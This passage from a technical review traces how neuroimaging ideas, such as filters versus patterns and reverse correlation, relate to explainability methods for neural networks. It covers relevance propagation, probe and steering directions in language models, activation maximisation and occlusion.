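The derivation assumes a linear model, and most nonlinear models have no equally simple formula. It also assumes that the signal is uncorrelated with the distractors. Suppose the heartbeat gets stronger during the task, so that *s* and *d* have a correlation of 0.5. The filter (1, −1) still recovers *s* perfectly, but the pattern becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the second channel appears on the map. Haufe and colleagues consider this acceptable, since that channel now carries information about the signal. They add that prediction accuracies and channel-by-channel maps can't separate correlated processes either.

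A poor filter causes a similar error. If *s* and *d* are again independent, the filter (1, −½) leaves half of the heartbeat in the estimate, and the formula gives the pattern (1.2, 0.4). Because the pattern's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the estimate, the researcher should check how well the classifier predicts before interpreting its pattern.

### How often the weights mislead

To measure the problem, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each. The signal made up 10 per cent of the data, a distractor 60 per cent and random noise the rest. Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights produced filters that correlated with the true pattern at 0.44. Two common penalties raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. The patterns computed from the same filters correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid that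 contained only the distractor. These weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test.

They also tested the method on five minutes of EEG from a person resting with closed eyes. If a brain rhythm comes from one small area, its pattern should look like the field that a single electrical source produces on the scalp. The patterns of the five strongest alpha-band components each had a correlation of at least 0.96 with such a field, while the highest correlation for any filter was 0.56.

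In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that Haufe and colleagues had chosen special cases with a weak signal. For their own analysis, they used a resting recording with 38 usable channels from electrodes inside the skull of one patient with epilepsy. They divided the recording into made-up trials of two kinds and added an artificial response to one kind. They therefore knew which channels contained the signal, while the noise and its correlations were real. They varied the response's strength and the number of channels that received it, and trained two types of linear classifier on each version.

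Channels without the signal ranked highly only when the signal was weak, and in most versions they were unlikely to be among the ten channels with the largest weights. Channel-by-channel tests produced false positives too, when the signal was strong, so they are an imperfect standard of comparison.

This reply concerns how often weights mislead and does not challenge the algebra. Some of its reassuring results also come from simulations in which most channels received the signal, leaving few that could be false positives. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda observed that in real recordings of this kind, typically only 2 to 20 per cent of channels respond selectively to a condition such as seeing faces. They concede that it is hard to tell which of their simulated cases a given dataset resembles. A researcher can avoid guessing by computing the pattern, which takes one matrix multiplication.

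### Signal and distractor in deep networks

*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) extended Haufe and colleagues' work on brain recordings to deep networks. It borrowed their terms and two-channel example, and described its method as a generalisation of the neuroimaging theory. Sven Dähne was an author of both papers.

Kindermans and colleagues argued that an explanation method for deep networks should at least work for a linear model, and that the popular ones did not. In the two-channel classifier with *s* = 1 and *d* = 3, the measurements are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. The gradient is the filter, (1, −1). Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (4, −3). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same result, as does the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer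 by layer. Kindermans and colleagues would multiply the weights by only the signal part of the input, (1, 0), which gives (1, 0).

Whether (4, −3) is wrong depends on the question. It accurately describes the classifier's arithmetic, in which the second channel lowered the total by 3, and anyone predicting the effect of losing that electrode needs to know this. The answer (1, 0) shows which part of the input carried the signal. Kindermans and colleagues say that maps of the model's function, the signal, and the signal's contribution to the output complement each other. That fits poorly with their stronger claim that the older methods fail to give the correct explanation of a linear model.

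To extend the idea, they treated each neuron of a deep network as a small linear filter with its own signal and distractor. A neuron with inputs *x* and weights *w* computes *y* = *w* · *x*. They then compared several rules for estimating the signal part of *x*:

| What the rule treats as signal | Estimate | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input | *x* | Basic relevance propagation |
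| The part along the weights | *w* *y* / (*w* · *w*) | Implicit in two earlier methods for projecting activity back to pixels, DeConvNet and Guided BackProp |
| The part along the pattern | *a* *y*, with *a* = Cov(*x*, *y*) / Var(*y*) | Same formula as in neuroimaging |
| The part along one of two patterns | *a*₊ *y* if *y* > 0, otherwise *a*₋ *y* | New |

The last rule accounts for a nonlinearity. In many image networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so its weights only have to cancel the distractors that occur when the sum is positive. These may differ from the distractors that occur when it is negative.

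PatternNet, the resulting method for visualizing the signal, runs the same backward pass as a gradient calculation but with the patterns *a*₊ in place of the weights. PatternAttribution instead uses the product of each weight and the matching entry of *a*₊, which gives a heat map of contributions to the output.

Kindermans and colleagues tested the rules on VGG-16, a standard network for classifying photographs. In the first test, they subtracted the estimated signal from a neuron's input and measured how strongly the best weighted sum of the remainder correlated with the neuron's output. A weaker correlation meant a better estimate. Taking the part of the input along the weights as the signal did somewhat better than using a random direction in the first layer and hardly better in the higher ones. Both kinds of pattern did much better in every layer, and the two-pattern rule was best in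 the final layers. This test favours the patterns, because Kindermans and colleagues had derived them by minimising the same correlation, although they measured the results on new images.

The second test did not have this bias. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the patches with their average colour, starting with those the heat map marked as most important. If the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly. It fell fastest, by a large margin, with the two-pattern rule. The single pattern, which uses the neuroimaging formula unchanged, did worse than both older rules and beat only a random order. So the formula did not work well in a deep network until it was adapted to the nonlinearity.

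Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found a more serious fault in *When Explanations Lie*. When they replaced the final layer of VGG-16 with random weights, the PatternAttribution map kept its shape, although its sign could flip. The final layer determines which class the network outputs, so a map that barely depends on that layer can't explain why the output was "cat" instead of "dog".

The pattern formula helps to explain this, because multiplying a filter by Σ pulls it towards the direction in which the data vary most. In the two-channel data, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their patterns are proportional to (2, 1) and (1, 1), which are only 18 degrees apart. A deep network repeats this multiplication in every layer, and the backward pass drifts towards a single direction whatever the starting point. Sixt and colleagues accept that this drift may even be desirable in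 PatternNet, if it is towards the signal. They could not prove that it must happen in PatternAttribution, but they observed it in their experiments.

Explainable AI researchers still use the original formula for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) restates it as a remedy for suppressor variables, which are inputs, like the second channel, that improve a prediction without containing the signal.

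### Probe directions in language models

A map is much less meaningful for a language model than for a brain, because a single coordinate of an activation vector has no location comparable to a voxel's. Researchers are more interested in directions. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as sentiment from the activations, and may then steer the model, pushing the activations along some direction to change its behaviour. The distinction between filter and pattern affects which direction they should choose.

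The connection runs through linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two classes. If *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average activations of the classes, its filter is

*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)

Multiplying the weights by Σ gives a pattern proportional to *μ*₊ − *μ*₋. This classifier's pattern is therefore the difference of class means, which language-model researchers often use for steering. The weights of a logistic-regression probe are also a filter, although the probe has no such exact formula.

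In Haufe and colleagues' two-class example, the filter is (1, 2) and the class means differ along (1, 0). Moving a data point along the filter raises the classifier's score more than twice as fast as moving it the same distance along the difference of means. However, most of that movement is in the second channel, where the classes have the same average. Moving the point far enough along the filter therefore gets it classified as the other class, but it doesn't resemble a typical member of that class.

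Some researchers still steer with probe weights. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the weights of logistic-regression probes that distinguish pairs of emotions, scales them to unit length and uses them to steer a 70-billion-parameter model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the difference of means, which depends only on the centres of the two classes, with a probe direction trained to separate them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares a difference of means, a version corrected for covariance and logistic regression, and places them on a "probe-versus-steer geometry". It credits these methods to machine learning's probing literature. The link to neuroimaging here is only mathematical. Linear discriminant analysis dates from 1936, so both fields could have taken it from statistics.

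Two papers from November 2026 do credit Haufe and colleagues. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied the internal states of two language models while the models wrote out their reasoning. They copied each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. They trained probes to predict this outcome from the state. Citing Haufe and colleagues, Mehrafarin and Konstas built their steering directions from class means instead of probe weights.

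They also checked how much the choice mattered in 150 probes across 25 tasks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99, as expected if logistic regression behaves much like linear discriminant analysis. The probe's weights and its pattern had a median cosine of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. So the weights and the pattern differ greatly in real language models, at least for this property.

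In the other paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences of choosing the wrong direction, though in a vision model. They wanted to train a bird classifier to ignore the background. In their training photographs every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the classifier could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. They penalised its sensitivity to a "background" direction in the network's activations, then measured its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. With the penalty along the least-squares filter, accuracy was about 61 per cent for a linear classifier and 63 per cent for a nonlinear one. Penalties along the difference of means raised it above 94 per cent for both.

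Making a model insensitive to the filter direction does not make it insensitive to the signal. In the two-channel example, a readout with weights (1, 1) does not change when the data move along the filter (1, −1), but it still responds to *s*. Deleting the filter direction from the data does not remove the signal either, because what remains is proportional to *s* + 2*d*, which has a correlation of 0.45 with *s*. Deleting the pattern direction (1, 0) does remove the signal and leaves only *d*.

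Fel and colleagues also tried directions between the filter and the difference of means, and some past the difference of means. Accuracy was about equally good over a range that included the difference of means, though the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better slightly past it. They also apply the distinction between filters and patterns to sparse autoencoders. The encoder acts as a filter because it detects a feature, and the decoder acts as a pattern because it adds the feature back into the activations.

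Differences of means also tend to be more reproducible than probe weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions. Even the least similar pair of mean differences typically had a cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for the probe weights in the two models. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions from separate halves of the data. In one model with English text, the agreement was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probe weights. In Yoruba, both were close to zero, and the difference was too uncertain to show that either method was better. Which method is more reproducible may also depend on the layer and on the penalty used to train the probe. Haufe and colleagues had found the same difference in reproducibility in simulations, and explained it by the filter's dependence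 on noise that varies between datasets.

A reproducible direction can still be the wrong one. If the true statements in a dataset are longer on average than the false ones, the difference of means mixes length with truth, just as the heartbeat entered the pattern when it was correlated with the task. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the background direction from pictures of the same 64 birds on both backgrounds. Such matched pairs are easy to make when a researcher can paste a bird onto a new scene, but much harder for a property such as whether a statement is true.

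## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its Berlin origins

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output score among its inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Most of them worked in Berlin, and one, Klaus-Robert Müller, had published since at least 2006 on brain–computer interfaces, which turn EEG signals into commands for a machine. The method is therefore an obvious place to look for ideas borrowed from neuroscience.

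### Sharing out the score

Bach and colleagues objected to gradient maps because the gradient at an image has no direct relation to the size of that image's score. They wanted to assign each pixel a number so that the numbers added up to the score. A positive number would be evidence for the class, and a negative one evidence against it.

The procedure starts at the output, whose relevance is the score itself. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron *i* has activation *x*ᵢ and a weight *w*ᵢⱼ to neuron *j*, its contribution is *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, and it receives

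*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevance it receives from them. This step repeats layer by layer down to the pixels. The fractions used to divide each neuron's relevance sum to 1, so every layer has the same total, a property called conservation. Many neurons also add a constant, or bias, to their weighted sum. The bias absorbs some of the relevance, so conservation is then only approximate.

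Suppose a network has two inputs, 2 and 1. Hidden neuron *a* has weights (1, −1) and computes 1. Hidden neuron *b* has weights (1, 1) and computes 3. The output is 2*a* + *b* = 5, so *a* receives a relevance of 2 and *b* receives 3. Neuron *a* passes 4 to the first input and −2 to the second, while *b* passes on 2 and 1. In total, the inputs receive 6 and −1, which add up to the output of 5.

Conservation alone is a weak requirement. The total would still be right if every pixel received an equal share of the score, or if the first pixel received all of it. Bach and colleagues therefore presented their method as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and offered several.

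The formula above is the basic rule. It becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount *ε*, at the price of losing some relevance. The alpha-beta rule handles positive contributions *z*⁺ and negative contributions *z*⁻ separately:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*α* *z*ᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ⁺ − *β* *z*ᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ⁻) *R*ⱼ, with *α* − *β* = 1

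With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance. The table compares the rules for a single neuron with weights (1, −1). The neuron's output, and therefore its relevance, is 1 in both columns.

| Method | Inputs (2, 1) | Inputs (10, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Basic rule | (2, −1) | (10, −9) |
| Epsilon rule, *ε* = 1 | (1, −0.5) | (5, −4.5) |
| Alpha-beta rule, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
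| Positive contributions only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The last row does not show that the second input lowered the output. Researchers chose among the rules largely by trying them. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while the positive-only setting was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

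### A Taylor expansion for each neuron

Some of the same researchers soon looked for a principle behind the rules. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues started from a root point, an input *x̃* at which the function is zero. Near such a point,

*f*(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x̃*) (*x*ᵢ − *x̃*ᵢ)

and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. For a whole network, a useful root is hard to find. The search is slow, and the nearest root may be an image that looks identical to the original. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by making a separate expansion for every neuron, where roots are easy to calculate.

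Consider again the neuron with inputs (2, 1) and weights (1, −1). Its output is zero wherever the two inputs are equal, which leaves a choice of roots:

- Shrinking both inputs together leads to (0, 0). The differences are (2, 1), and multiplying them by the weights gives (2, −1), the basic rule.
- Lowering only the input with the positive weight leads to (1, 1) and gives (1, 0), the positive-only rule.
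- The nearest root is (1.5, 1.5). It gives (0.5, 0.5), which amounts to sharing relevance by squared weights.

Montavon and colleagues limited the choice of roots to inputs a layer can receive and required that no relevance be negative. They state that the second condition assumes a model without contradictory evidence. Their derivation therefore supports the positive-only rule only if one accepts that assumption, and a neuron with a negative contribution violates it. The theory also excludes positive biases, which trained networks often have, so they treated these as extra neurons.

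The basic rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in networks that have no biases and use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The two-neuron network above outputs 3*x*₁ − *x*₂, so its gradient is (3, −1), and multiplying by the inputs gives (6, −1) again. The results are equal because an active neuron's relevance is its activation times the gradient at that neuron, and the activation cancels with the denominator of the rule.

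That weakens one common argument for the method. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that relevance propagation avoids gradient shattering, the noise-like fluctuation of gradients in deep networks, because it does not rely on gradients. This argument can't be right for the basic rule in a ReLU network, so it can only apply to the other rules.

### What the EEG work supplied

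At least two of the six researchers who introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 had worked on brain–computer interfaces. Müller's earlier papers covered a competition for such systems, spatial filters for single EEG trials and classifiers that work across people. In 2011 he published an EEG tutorial with Haufe and Blankertz, who later worked together on the paper about filters and patterns. Wojciech Samek had helped test an interface under everyday distractions. But Müller and Samek also worked on image annotation with Alexander Binder, and in 2009 Müller had helped propose using gradients to explain individual decisions.

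The method itself shows little influence from EEG. None of the 60 references in Bach and colleagues' paper is about EEG, and the paper does not cite Haufe and colleagues. Two of the references are neuroimaging papers by Rasmussen and colleagues on sensitivity maps, which Bach and colleagues cite as examples of the gradient approach they wanted to replace.

The paper explicitly builds on work in image classification. Much of it concerns "bag of words" classifiers, which describe a picture by how often certain small visual features occur in it. Uijlings and colleagues had already divided the score of one such classifier exactly among the picture's local features, and Bach and colleagues generalised that step to other classifiers. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) lists two further methods from 2006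 and 2013 that divide a prediction among its inputs.

Montavon and colleagues trace the Taylor expansion to econometrics, where Bazen and Joutard had generalised a method that Oaxaca used in 1973 to study wage differences between men and women. They also cite Haufe and colleagues for the remark that linear models "readily provide explanations", an odd use of a paper about how easily the weights of such models mislead.

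Müller and Samek also did EEG research, and they may well have brought habits of thought from it to relevance propagation, such as the wish to explain single trials. But no citation or statement identifies a rule or equation that they took from EEG research, and the method's documented sources are outside that field.

### Relevance maps for single trials

Relevance propagation also found use in neuroimaging. Sturm, Bach and colleagues, including Samek and Müller, first applied it to EEG in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (2016). The recordings came from ten people who had imagined moving either a hand or a foot, or either the left or the right hand. The input was the strength of the 9–13 Hz rhythm at 58 or 118 electrodes over three seconds. A network with 500 hidden units classified the imagined movement, and the basic relevance propagation rule assigned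 a relevance to each electrode at each moment.

Sturm and colleagues compared the network with a standard linear method, which finds combinations of channels whose power differs most between the two conditions, then separates the conditions with linear discriminant analysis. They describe the accuracies as comparable, but the network did worse for eight of the ten people and averaged 75 per cent against the linear method's 82. The network's relevance maps were more detailed, though. They covered single moments in single trials, while the linear method yields one set of scalp patterns for a whole class of trials. When Sturm and colleagues averaged the maps over a class, the results closely resembled the linear method's patterns.

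In trials that the network got wrong or was unsure about, some relevance lay over the back and front of the head. Sturm and colleagues suggest that visual activity and eye movements had influenced the decision. That is plausible, but the maps can't confirm it. Frontal relevance could mean that eye movements had skewed the decision, or that the network was using the frontal electrodes to cancel them out, like the second channel in Haufe and colleagues' example. Sturm and colleagues checked the maps by judging whether they looked physiologically reasonable.

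EEG researchers nevertheless adopted the approach. *EEGNet* (2016), which presents a compact network for brain–computer interfaces, mentions the earlier EEG use of relevance propagation but uses DeepLIFT, a similar method that compares each activation with its value for a reference input. Bang and Lee (2021), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Subject-Independent Motor Imagery Classification*, used relevance propagation to examine whether a classifier that works across people depends on brain activity or on noise. *EEG-PRISM* (2026) cites, among other studies, one that selects EEG features by their relevance and another that detects attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children.

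### Pixel flipping

To test heat maps without judging them by eye, Bach and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from −1 to 1, and flipped pixels by reversing their sign. Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance first made the score for the correct digit fall sharply, while flipping those with relevance near zero hardly affected it.

Blank parts of the image also affected the network's output. When Bach and colleagues flipped only high-scoring pixels outside the strokes of a 3, the network began to classify it as an 8, because the empty space on the left had been evidence for a 3. They concluded that an object's outline is a poor standard for judging a heat map.

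For photographs, researchers in the group replaced whole regions instead of flipping pixels. Samek and colleagues report that the classification score fell faster when they ordered the regions by relevance propagation than by squared gradients.

The test somewhat favours the method. In a linear classifier, flipping a pixel from *x*ᵢ to −*x*ᵢ changes the score by −2*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, which is minus twice the pixel's relevance under the basic rule. A gradient map measures sensitivity to small changes, and flipping is a large one. Altered images may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall partly for that reason. Retraining the network after each removal deals with this problem but changes the model under study.

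Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, used removal with retraining on EEG from 88 young people, 40 of them autistic, who were looking at faces while the network had to identify which of four emotions each face showed. Removing the inputs that relevance propagation ranked highest lowered accuracy significantly more than random removal at only some of the levels tested. No method was best throughout, and Mayor-Torres and colleagues recommended a version of SmoothGrad with squared gradients because it is the easiest to implement.

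Their comparison of autistic and non-autistic participants is more worrying. The relevance maps differed significantly between the two groups, especially for negative emotions, but the maps from SmoothGrad, its squared version, PatternNet and PatternAttribution did not. A researcher's choice of method could therefore determine whether a study reports a group difference.

### Maps that ignore the later layers

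Sixt and colleagues found a general fault in methods that replace the gradient's backward pass with special rules. The two-neuron network shows the cause. Under the positive-only rule, neuron *a* passes all its relevance to the first input, and *b* passes two thirds to the first and one third to the second. The second input's share must therefore lie between zero and one third, whatever class the output represents. Adding layers on top can only narrow that range.

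Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a long chain of such non-negative steps converges to a single direction, so every class gets the same map up to scale. The basic rule and DeepLIFT avoid this problem because they allow negative shares, which can prevent the convergence.

They tested the prediction on 200 photographs with two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each photograph they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. On one picture, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. The popular setting *α* = 2, *β* = 1 converged too. The positive-only rule had been recommended for deeper networks because of its stability, which may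 have been partly a result of this convergence.

A partial remedy already in use applied the basic rule to the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes this as a suggested "best practice". Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16 it lets the final layers brighten or dim whole areas of the map but not pick out different details within them. In ResNet-50 it did not solve the problem. They accept that the problem may matter little in some applications, such as brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the diagnosis and little in the image contradicts them.

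Five of the six researchers behind the 2015 method, including Sebastian Bach (by then publishing as Sebastian Lapuschkin), answered this line of criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They criticized the test that replaces a network's later layers with random weights and requires the map to change. They showed that pure noise passes this test perfectly because two noisy maps never resemble each other. The test therefore gives noisy gradient maps an unfair advantage.

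Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer on top can make the grass relevant. In a ResNet, where skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the originals. When they replaced image patches with blurred copies, several versions of relevance propagation predicted the effect on the score much better than gradients or integrated gradients did.

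These are good reasons not to rank methods by randomisation alone, but they don't explain why the maps for the cat and the spaniel barely differ. That comparison leaves the network intact and changes only the class, so neither noise nor leftover structure from randomisation can be the cause. A method with this fault can still do well on the blurring test, because most photographs in the standard dataset have a single main object, and a map that highlights it will score well whichever class it is meant to explain.

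Both sides agree that an explanation should depend on what the model has learned. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) treats the insensitivity as an open puzzle, and suggests reading the maps as a picture of the input information a network uses, rather than as a score for each input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists failed sanity checks as the typical risk of modified backward rules. Other researchers keep adjusting the rules. *EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes them by evolutionary search, then subtracts a map for all classes from the map for one class. The resulting maps look sharper, but Sixt and colleagues had found that an earlier subtraction method made classes easier to tell apart without removing the underlying convergence.

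### From images to transformers

The conservation principle also applies to networks that process text. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) extends it to recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, by unfolding the steps into one long network. The basic rule covers only activations multiplied by fixed weights, but transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by each other. Their attention layers form weighted sums of information from earlier words, and the weights are themselves activations that depend on the input.

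Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, for an output of 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to each factor, so the total relevance is 4, twice the output. A transformer version can treat the attention weight as a constant and give all the relevance to the value, which restores the total but leaves out how the attention weight was computed. It can also give each factor half. Both options conserve relevance, so conservation is not enough to choose between them, as was already true of the rules for a single neuron in 2015. Mechanistic interpretability researchers face the same choice when they use these rules in relevance patching, which estimates the causal effect of internal activations.

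## Preferred stimuli, lesions and activation patching

Saliency and relevance maps mostly explain a network's output in terms of its input. Neuroscientists who study individual neurons instead look for the stimulus that makes a neuron respond, and they damage part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. Interpretability researchers now run both kinds of experiment on the units inside artificial networks.

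### Reverse correlation

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To find out what makes a neuron spike, an experimenter can present random noise and average the stretches of noise that came just before each spike. *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses* (Rajan and Bialek, 2013) traces this method, called reverse correlation, to hearing research by de Boer and colleagues, who wanted to separate the inner ear's filtering of sound from the nonlinear step that generates spikes.

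The underlying model has two stages. Let *s* be the stimulus, written as a list of numbers such as the sound pressure at 50 successive moments. The neuron forms a weighted sum of these numbers, then spikes with a probability that depends only on the sum:

*P*(spike | *s*) = *φ*(*k* · *s*)

The weights *k* are a filter, as in a linear classifier, and *φ* can be a threshold or another nonlinear function. In *Spike-triggered covariance*, Samengo and Gollisch (2012) state that the average stimulus before a spike points along *k* if all stimuli of the same overall size are equally likely. Gaussian white noise, in which each number is drawn independently from the same bell curve, meets this condition.

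The reason is a symmetry. Reflecting any stimulus in the line along *k* gives a stimulus of the same size, which is just as likely to occur. The reflection also has the same weighted sum, so it is just as likely to cause a spike. The two stimuli differ only in their parts at right angles to *k*, which are opposite and cancel in the average. Every stimulus has such a partner, so the average lies along *k*, whatever the shape of *φ*.

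If the stimuli are correlated Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the average points along Σ*k* instead of along the neuron's filter *k*. Haufe and colleagues used the same formula to turn a filter into a pattern, but an experimenter who wants the filter has to undo the multiplication by Σ.

The method also fails for neurons that respond equally to a stimulus and its negative. One example is the complex cell in the visual cortex, which in the standard model squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. It responds just as strongly to a striped pattern when light and dark are swapped, so the stimuli before its spikes average to zero even though the cell is highly selective. For such cells, researchers compare variances instead of averages, looking for directions in which the stimuli before spikes vary more or less than stimuli in general.

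Computational neuroscientists have also applied reverse correlation to artificial networks. *Motion detection based on recurrent network dynamics* describes a model of a motion-sensitive area of the visual cortex. The modellers presented two million noise stimuli to the model's units and converted each unit's activity into spike counts, so that they could apply the method they had already used on that brain area. This borrowing is documented, but it took place within neuroscience.

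With an artificial network there is usually a quicker way, because the gradient shows how a unit responds to small changes in every input at once. The two approaches are closely related. For Gaussian noise with variance *σ*² and a unit with response *f*, a result from statistics called Stein's lemma gives

average of noise × *f*(*x* + noise) = *σ*² × average of the gradient of *f* at *x* + noise

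The left side is reverse correlation with noise added to the input *x*. The right side is, up to a constant, a SmoothGrad map before absolute values are taken. With enough samples, the two maps are the same. The equation would hold even if neither field knew of the other's work, so it is not evidence of borrowing.

### Searching for the best input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, replaced random stimuli with a search. For a unit with activation *h*, they looked for

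*x*\* = the input *x* of size *ρ* that makes *h*(*x*) as large as possible

Without the fixed size, the search could often raise the activation just by scaling up the input. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, then repeatedly moved them a small step along the gradient and rescaled the image until the activation almost stopped rising. They called this activation maximisation. For a unit in the first layer, the best input is proportional to the unit's weights, which is also what reverse correlation would find.

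They tried it on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. Nine random starting points mostly led to roughly the same picture, which surprised them because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of its input. Some of the pictures for the digit networks looked like distorted digits, and some for the natural images showed corners. On 20 × 20 pixel patches, however, the search no longer settled on one picture.

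Finding several best inputs can be informative. In the complex-cell model, if the two filters are at right angles and equally long, every mixture of them with the right overall size gives the same maximum, so searches from different starting points produce stripes in different positions. A single picture would wrongly suggest that the position matters. Le and colleagues addressed this in 2010 by measuring how the activation curves around the best input, which shows how the input can change without losing much activation. Their web page *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* cites a 2006 paper by Berkes and Wiskott on receptive fields (the parts or features of a stimulus that drive a neuron). In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) state that Le's group extended an idea from that paper, so the borrowing of the curvature analysis is documented.

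The evidence that activation maximisation came from neuroscience is weaker. Erhan and colleagues compare their approach to the way neuroscientists analyse individual neurons, and remark that some of their units resembled complex cells, but they do not say that the technique came from neuroscience. They describe it as new to the best of their knowledge, and they cite no method of searching for a neuron's best stimulus. Later researchers working on image classifiers, including Simonyan and colleagues, attribute the technique to them.

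### Deconvolution and occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus objected that activation maximisation needs a careful starting point and does not show which changes a unit ignores. They instead took the nine images that activated a unit most and projected each activation back to the pixels. The procedure sets all other activations in the layer to zero and then works down through the network, reversing three operations in each layer:

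- Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region. The projection puts the value back where it came from, which the network recorded on the way up.
- Rectification sets negative values to zero, and the projection does the same.
- Filtering combines values from the layer below. The projection applies the same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

In signal processing, deconvolution means undoing the effect of a filter. Flipped filters do not generally undo it, so the result is an approximate picture of what activated the unit. Zeiler and Fergus took the procedure from a network they had designed with a colleague in 2011 to learn without labels.

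Nine images that activated one unit seemed to have little in common until the projections highlighted the grass in the background. The projections also exposed gaps and artefacts in the first two layers of a leading image classifier, so Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters and moved them in smaller steps. After these changes, the share of images whose correct label was not among the network's top five guesses fell by 1.7 percentage points.

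Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to see which parts of the image the classifier relied on. Covering a Pomeranian's face but not its ball changed the predicted class to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Knowing what activates a unit therefore does not show how much the output depends on that unit.

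This occlusion test resembles the removal of voxels in the 1995 PET study, except that it covers many pixels at once and reruns the network each time. Zeiler and Fergus do not cite the PET study, and their only reference related to neuroscience is the paper by Berkes and Wiskott. The only sign of a link between the occlusion test and neuroscience is their vocabulary, since they write of "stimuli" that "excite" parts of the network.

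### Tuning curves for curve detectors

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured such curves for ten units in the image network InceptionV1. The article is part of the *Distill* series on circuits, where mechanistic interpretability got its name. Each unit responded most to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotated away from it. As one unit's response faded, another's rose, so together the units covered nearly all orientations.

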